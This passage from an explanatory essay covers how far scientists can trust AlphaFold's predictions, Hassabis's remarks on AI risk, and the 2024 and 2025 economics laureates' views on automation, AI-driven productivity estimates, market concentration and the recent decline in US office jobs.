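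Jumper accepts much of this. He distinguishes between predicting a result, controlling it and understanding it. By understanding, he means a set of facts small enough to fit on an index card and pass to another person. AlphaFold makes predictions, but people still have to work out the understanding for themselves. Jumper thinks trust comes from testing, however, and he told the Lindau panel that scientists have long worked without this kind of understanding. Crystallographers, for example, may find conditions that make a protein crystallise without knowing why they work.

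A study of the human protein midnolin, which Jumper described in his 2026 interview, shows how far researchers can test AlphaFold's predictions. Researchers knew that cells use midnolin to dispose of other proteins, but not how it recognises them. They ran AlphaFold on midnolin together with nearly 500 candidates, and in about 40 per cent of cases the predicted structure showed midnolin gripping a piece of the other protein. When the team removed that piece from about ten of the proteins, cells no longer destroyed nine of them. The remaining one was only partly protected, but AlphaFold had predicted two places where midnolin could grip it, and removing both protected it fully. As Baker's answer would lead one to expect, the researchers learned how midnolin works without knowing how AlphaFold had arrived at its prediction.

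Experiments of this kind settle only the cases that someone tests. AlphaFold's database has more than 200 million predicted structures, compared with about 200,000 structures from experiments. For untested proteins, users rely on AlphaFold's record with other proteins, which is a good guide only if theirs are similar. Jumper therefore wants to know what was in a program's training data and whether the test cases resemble real use. He also favours testing on data that appear after training. In one hard test, AlphaFold predicts proteins with supposedly new folds about as accurately as others. But some of those folds may be new arrangements of familiar pieces, and AlphaFold 2 works out the local pieces first.

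Understanding how a program works also helps people improve it. Many outsiders thought AlphaFold 2 succeeded because its design accounted for the fact that rotating a protein doesn't change its shape. When Jumper's team removed that feature, they lost only two or two and a half points of the 30-point gain. The developers also made films of the shape emerging inside the network, and found that the network did most of its work on geometry and little on comparing related sequences. They cut back the part that made those comparisons, and the predictions got better.

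Baker's answer is right for a biologist who needs a protein structure and can check it. It is less helpful when checking is impossible or would come too late, so Hopfield's worry about unexplained systems applies more to general AI than to AlphaFold.

### Use, limits and medicine

By June 2026 more than 3 million people in over 190 countries had used AlphaFold, according to Machine Learning Street Talk, and users often combine it with experiments. Researchers studying how the body carries cholesterol had a blurred image of the protein involved, and AlphaFold's prediction fitted almost exactly inside it and supplied the missing detail. A structural biologist who works on malaria drugs had tried for four or five years to solve one structure, then solved it in two or three months with AlphaFold's help. He now aims to train 100 African scientists a year to use it. Google DeepMind helps pay for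 the training, so he isn't impartial, but the time saved is large.

AlphaFold also has well-known limits. It usually gives one shape for a protein, although many proteins switch between several as they work. Some stretches of protein have no fixed shape to predict. AlphaFold 2 is also poor at predicting the effect of changing a single amino acid, because the change makes little difference to the family of sequences it relies on. That is a serious gap in medicine, where a single change can cause disease. AlphaFold 2 could not handle drug molecules unless they were proteins. AlphaFold 3 can predict where a small drug molecule attaches to a protein, but attaching is only the first of many things a drug has to do.

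There is less evidence from patients. Baker said in his October 2024 call that regulators had approved one medicine based on a protein designed from scratch, a vaccine by his colleague Neil King. King's team had designed the vaccine's central particle with older physics-based methods, so the vaccine supports Baker's hopes for protein design but provides little evidence about AI.

A better test of AI is rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs that Insilico Medicine found with generative AI. In a Phase 2a trial, a small test of safety and early signs of benefit, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20 in those on placebo, according to results published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. These results are encouraging, but the groups were too small and the trial too short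 to establish that the drug works. AI may shorten the search for a molecule, but testing it in patients still takes time. The trial did not test AlphaFold, and one promising drug does not show whether AI-designed drugs do better than others.

### Hassabis on risk, and two changes of job

Hassabis calls AI a tool for science, but he also worries about its risks. In his Stockholm interview he spent about a minute on his biggest concerns. In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT came out, he said he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", as Perrigo (2025) recalled in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*. In February 2025 he asked how anyone could stop "bad actors" from using general-purpose AI for harm, and expected companies to build powerful agents, which carry out tasks on their own, because they would be more useful, according to Axios' *Google's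 Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025). At Stanford in June 2026 he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading companies and called for "smart regulation" that could keep pace, as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported. His description of AI systems as tools in the October 2024 call fits AlphaFold well but fits agents less well, since they decide more of the steps for themselves.

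Both AlphaFold laureates have since changed jobs. Jumper announced in June 2026 that he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic, as Singh reported in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*. Hassabis stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive on 5 August, in a restructuring that followed delays to new models and several prominent departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He is now chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026). He still runs Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company, according to 杨's *DeepMind 重组* (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews.

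## Acemoglu and Johnson: who directs AI and who gains

As head of Google DeepMind, Hassabis could decide which AI systems a large laboratory would build. Acemoglu and Johnson think that who makes such decisions largely determines who gains from a technology.

Acemoglu and Johnson's reasoning draws on the research that won them the prize. According to Fortune (2026), Acemoglu prefers to classify economies by whether their institutions are inclusive or extractive, rather than talk about capitalism. Inclusive institutions give most people a say and a share in the gains, while extractive ones let a small group take most of the gains. A new machine may raise output, but its owners can keep the extra income unless workers can bargain for some of it, find better jobs or vote for a government that helps them. A small group that controls a technology can also develop it in the way that suits the group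 best.

In Johnson's first reactions call, it was Smith who made this connection, citing *Power and Progress*, the book on technology that Johnson and Acemoglu published in 2023. Johnson agreed. Who makes the decisions about new technology "reflects inclusivity, and can affect it as well", he said, according to the transcript on Nobel Prize Outreach's page *Simon Johnson*. So a country with a weak democracy may let a few people direct AI, and the wealth they gain may weaken its democracy further. Acemoglu feared in his own call that misuse of AI could produce a two-tier society, according to Nobel Prize Conversations. Hours after the announcement, the two argued that good jobs and a fair use of technology could help restore people's faith in democracy, as Brown (2024) reported in *Democracy is in a ‘tough stretch.’*

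The prize-winning research compared whole countries, many of them former European colonies, over centuries. It provides little evidence about who gains from a new machine inside one rich country, so Acemoglu and Johnson turn to the history of industry to study that question.

### Britain's factories and Johnson's Sheffield

British workers waited a long time for their share of the gains from the Industrial Revolution, although in the usual story, as Acemoglu summed it up in Equitable Growth's *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu*, it unleashed science and technology and everyone benefited. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but that real wages, meaning what pay could buy, rose by only 12 per cent. From 1840 to 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent.

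*Power and Progress* attributes the change to both technology and power. Early textile machines mostly replaced skilled workers such as handloom weavers, who could do little to resist because Parliament banned trade unions until 1824 and few workers could vote. Later the railways and engineering works created many new kinds of job, and workers organised and won political rights.

The dates only partly fit this account. Wages began to catch up around 1840, after sixty years, but most working men in the towns didn't get the vote until 1867. Allen gave more weight to investment, arguing that factory owners reinvested their profits until there was enough capital to raise the demand for labour. Better institutions probably helped wages grow without starting the rise.

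Johnson's own family lived through industrial decline. In his Stockholm interview, he said that his father's side had made screws in Sheffield for a hundred years and that his maternal grandfather ran one of the city's largest steel mills. Around the time he went to university in 1981, the city's industry fell into a very hard period, and his family's businesses were "more or less destroyed". He blamed this partly on the government's macroeconomic policy, which makes Sheffield an imperfect example of machines replacing workers. But it supports his broader view that political decisions help determine who keeps the gains from industry.

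Johnson also learned that view from Andrew Glyn, his Marxist tutor at Oxford, who taught him to ask who has power and how it shapes technology. Johnson told Nobel Prize Outreach that he has never been a Marxist.

Johnson's full-length episode covers his family's history in steel, the Industrial Revolution and the duties of inventors. He says, "With the great power to invent technology comes a great responsibility" (quoted in Nobel Prize Conversations, *Simon Johnson*, 2025). His theory suggests that a sense of responsibility won't be enough, because a company that turns down a profitable way to replace workers may lose business to one that adopts it.

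In the same episode he calls science fiction "history in reverse", an idea he had explained in Stockholm. Good science fiction, he said, imagines whole societies that have taken different paths with different technologies. He likes to ask which of Neal Stephenson's novels people will end up living in. *Snow Crash* is fairly dystopian, while *The Diamond Age* shows how AI might transform education. The novels illustrate his belief that the future is open, but fiction is weak support for it.

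### Replacing workers or assisting them

In his full-length episode, Acemoglu discusses how people can best use AI. According to Nobel Prize Outreach, he also says of research questions that "asking is hard" and that developing the answers is harder still. His own work on automation began when he changed the question he asked about technology. Economists used to treat technology as one thing that an economy has more or less of, and he admits he did the same for the first 15 years of his career. He now asks which tasks a technology takes away from people and which it gives them, as he told the economist Tyler Cowen in July 2026 in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*.

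Suppose, for example, that a firm's output depends on ten tasks, each earning a tenth of its income. Workers do six of them and machines do four, so workers get £60 of every £100. The firm then automates one of the workers' tasks, which cuts their share to half. Workers break even if the new machine raises the firm's income to £120. At £110 they get £55 and are worse off, and at £130 they get £65. Automation that saves the firm only a little money is therefore the worst kind for workers. New tasks for people can win back some of the lost share.

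Acemoglu told Cowen that he is not against automation, which has spared people a great deal of back-breaking work. He worries about automation without enough new tasks. When he and the economist Pascual Restrepo studied industrial robots in the United States, they found that wages fell for workers in jobs such as welding and painting. By contrast, he cited research by David Autor and co-authors showing that some 40 to 50 per cent of the work Americans do today is related to new tasks.

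Cowen wasn't convinced. He said that automation has accompanied rising prosperity since the Industrial Revolution, and that labour's share of US income has fallen only from 62 to 60 per cent once pay in company shares is counted. He also cited a study of France that found no harm to labour's share, and pointed out that new tasks often come from the machines themselves. Acemoglu accepted the last point but replied that the long rise in wages reflects automation and new tasks together, so it can't show what automation does alone. His answer is fair, but a drop of two percentage points is small. The evidence of harm is much stronger for particular groups of workers than for workers as a whole.

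Acemoglu's best evidence that a society can choose which kind of AI it gets comes from car factories. Japanese and South Korean carmakers, and to some extent German ones, redesigned jobs to create new tasks when they brought in robots, but American companies did not. Because the machines were similar, much of the choice lay in how managers used them.

Choosing a direction for a technology is harder while it is still being invented. A program that drafts contracts could let a junior lawyer take on more clients, or let a firm hire fewer junior lawyers. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that hospitals now want more radiologists, though many people had expected AI that reads scans to make them useless (冯, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, 2026). Governments can still change the incentives. For instance, if employers pay tax on wages but can deduct the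 cost of software quickly, the tax system favours replacing workers even where they would do the job as cheaply. In *Banquet speech*, Acemoglu said in Stockholm in December 2024 that people could "choose a direction for technology that creates more good jobs".

### Acemoglu's 2024 estimate

Acemoglu also doubted that AI would make economies much richer in the near future. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he estimated AI's effect on total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and equipment. He multiplied the share of tasks in the economy that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks.

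He took about 19.9 per cent of US tasks, weighted by their value, to be exposed to AI, and assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those within ten years:

0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks

He put the average saving in labour costs at 27 per cent. Labour makes up a little over half of the cost of such tasks, so the saving in total cost is smaller:

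0.27 × 0.535 ≈ 0.144, or 14.4 per cent

Multiplying the two results gives the gain over ten years:

0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent

The multiplication is sound for modest changes, but several inputs are out of date. The exposure figure came from a 2023 study of what language models of that time could speed up. The 23 per cent came from research on computer vision, and Acemoglu assumed it would hold for AI in general. The 27 per cent was the average of two experiments in which writers and customer-support staff used early AI assistants. Today's agents can carry out long tasks alone, so both the number of profitable uses and the saving on each could be much higher. Acemoglu also left out faster scientific discovery, which he didn't expect to matter much within ten years.

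He then lowered the estimate to 0.53 per cent, because he expected AI to help less with tasks that depend on context and have no clear measure of success. This adjustment may hold up better, because AI has improved fastest in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer.

Less cautious assumptions give a much larger gain. If companies found it profitable to use AI for half of the exposed tasks and saved half of the labour cost, the gain would be about 2.7 per cent, four times his estimate. Spread over ten years, that is still less than 0.3 per cent a year. A boom would need AI to affect far more of the economy or to create new products and discoveries, which this calculation doesn't cover.

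### Creative destruction and the firms at the top

The 2025 economics laureates are more hopeful about innovation. In Aghion and Howitt's theory, a company that invents a better product takes the market from the old leader and earns high profits until another company displaces it. Companies fund research in the hope of earning those profits, and the economy grows as each leader is replaced by the next.

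The same profits give the winner a reason to stop the process. In a simplified version of their model, a leading position is worth its yearly profit divided by the sum of the interest rate and the yearly chance of losing the position. With a profit of £10 million, an interest rate of 5 per cent and a 15 per cent chance of losing the position, it is worth £50 million. If the company can cut that chance to 5 per cent, by buying up rivals or lobbying for rules that keep them out, the value doubles to £100 million. In his October 2025 call, transcribed on Nobel Prize Outreach's page *Philippe Aghion*, Aghion described the risk that past innovators will block new ones as a "contradiction" at the heart of growth.

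He applied the point to AI that December at a discussion held by the Stockholm School of Economics. He said that if a few large firms such as Google and Microsoft monopolise AI, it will become "a barrier to growth".

The evidence on this danger is mixed. Furman (2026) reports in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out. Spending on data centres and their equipment runs at about $840 billion a year, far more than most newcomers can afford. But high share prices don't prove that anyone has shut out competitors, and OpenAI and Anthropic are newcomers that overtook older firms, though with a lot of money from Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Models with freely available weights also make entry easier, but Hinton thinks publishing the weights is crazy, so a policy that helps competition could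 make AI less safe.

Howitt's favourite example about jobs in the July 2026 episode is farming. About 150 years ago, half of North Americans had to work on farms, and today little more than 1 per cent can feed everyone. Nobody then could have guessed that the rest would become mechanics, pilots or bloggers. The example shows that people are bad at foreseeing new jobs, but former farm workers moved into work that farm machines couldn't do, and a general AI system might learn the new jobs too. Howitt himself says no theorem guarantees that new jobs will replace the old ones again.

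He is less sure that everyone will share in the gains. In a video for the World Economic Forum's *AI*, he says "we'll all be winners", but when Smith asked on the podcast whether future innovations would benefit all of humanity, he was "not entirely confident". He expects societies to be rich enough soon to look after everybody, whether or not they have a job, but finds the political influence of American billionaires hard to curb.

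Aghion recommends flexicurity for displaced workers. Under this Danish system, firms can dismiss people fairly easily, and the state supports and retrains them. In his October 2025 call, he described it as two years on a high income with help to find new work. On the podcast, he also recommended good schools, apprenticeships and rewards for employers who teach their staff to take initiative and lead teams. Howitt says nobody knows which jobs are coming, which makes retraining less effective.

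Mokyr comes closest to Acemoglu and Johnson. If technology worsens inequality, he told Smith, that is "the fault of politics and institutions". In *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr*, from December 2025, he asked who would control and regulate AI. All five economists think that markets alone won't spread the gains, but they would intervene at different points. Mokyr separates the technology from the politics of sharing its benefits. Aghion and Howitt would keep innovation going, protect competition and help those who lose their jobs. Acemoglu and Johnson would also try to change what companies invent and how they use it, so that fewer people need help afterwards. The published description of the August 2026 AI episode quotes none of the 2025 economists' remarks.

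### Output and productivity so far

The AI boom has raised US output, but mainly through spending. Furman used the Federal Reserve's economic model to simulate the economy without the surge in data centres. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces. American companies import about three-quarters of what they buy for data centres, and imports don't count towards US output, so the building boom raised GDP by only about 0.3 per cent. Rising share prices also make shareholders richer and more willing to spend, which brings the figure to about 0.6 per cent.

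These numbers can't test Acemoglu's estimate, because the simulation leaves out productivity gains. Furman calls the signs of such gains "debatable and not large". In July he told Yicai that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He meant output per hour, which, unlike Acemoglu's measure, also rises when workers get more equipment. Still, if he is right, AI has already produced a good part of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years.

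In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes that predate generative AI. Mihov calculated that total factor productivity fell in 2026.

Slow adoption could explain much of the disagreement. Furman thinks perhaps a tenth of firms have learned to use AI well and gained a lot from it, while most have barely begun and some are losing time on experiments. He expects productivity growth to rise from about 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year. Even if AI supplied only part of that extra percentage point, its contribution would exceed Acemoglu's ten-year total within a few years. Acemoglu's caution fits the record so far, but his figure now looks too low for the decade.

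### The missing office jobs

The most worrying signs for employment are in office work. In the United States, the main white-collar industries, such as finance, information and business services, grew steadily in the 2010s but have shed jobs since late 2022, according to the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026). Their output, which accounts for more than 40 per cent of GDP, has kept growing.

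The number of missing jobs depends heavily on the trend chosen for comparison. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, an economist at the institute, estimated that employment in these industries was about 3 million jobs, or 8 per cent, below its earlier path, and wrote that mass layoffs were not the main reason. He assumed that employment would have kept growing by 1.9 per cent a year, as it did from 2015 to 2019. If he had assumed 1.4 per cent instead, the estimate would be about 1.3 million jobs smaller after seven years of compounding. The decline in employment is firmer evidence, because measuring it does not require guessing what would have happened otherwise.

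Neither the shortfall nor the decline can show that AI is responsible, because a company that overhired during the pandemic and one that has given junior work to a chatbot will both advertise fewer posts. The Burning Glass Institute lists overhiring, streamlining and automation together as causes. ChatGPT had only just appeared when the job losses began, so AI can hardly have started them, though it may have prolonged them. Mihov calls AI an excuse for layoffs at technology companies that had overhired. Carollo and colleagues found small and mixed effects on employment in an analysis mostly finished by June 2026. Furman sees disruption among young workers and in certain industries, but he told Yicai in July that it had not yet spread widely.
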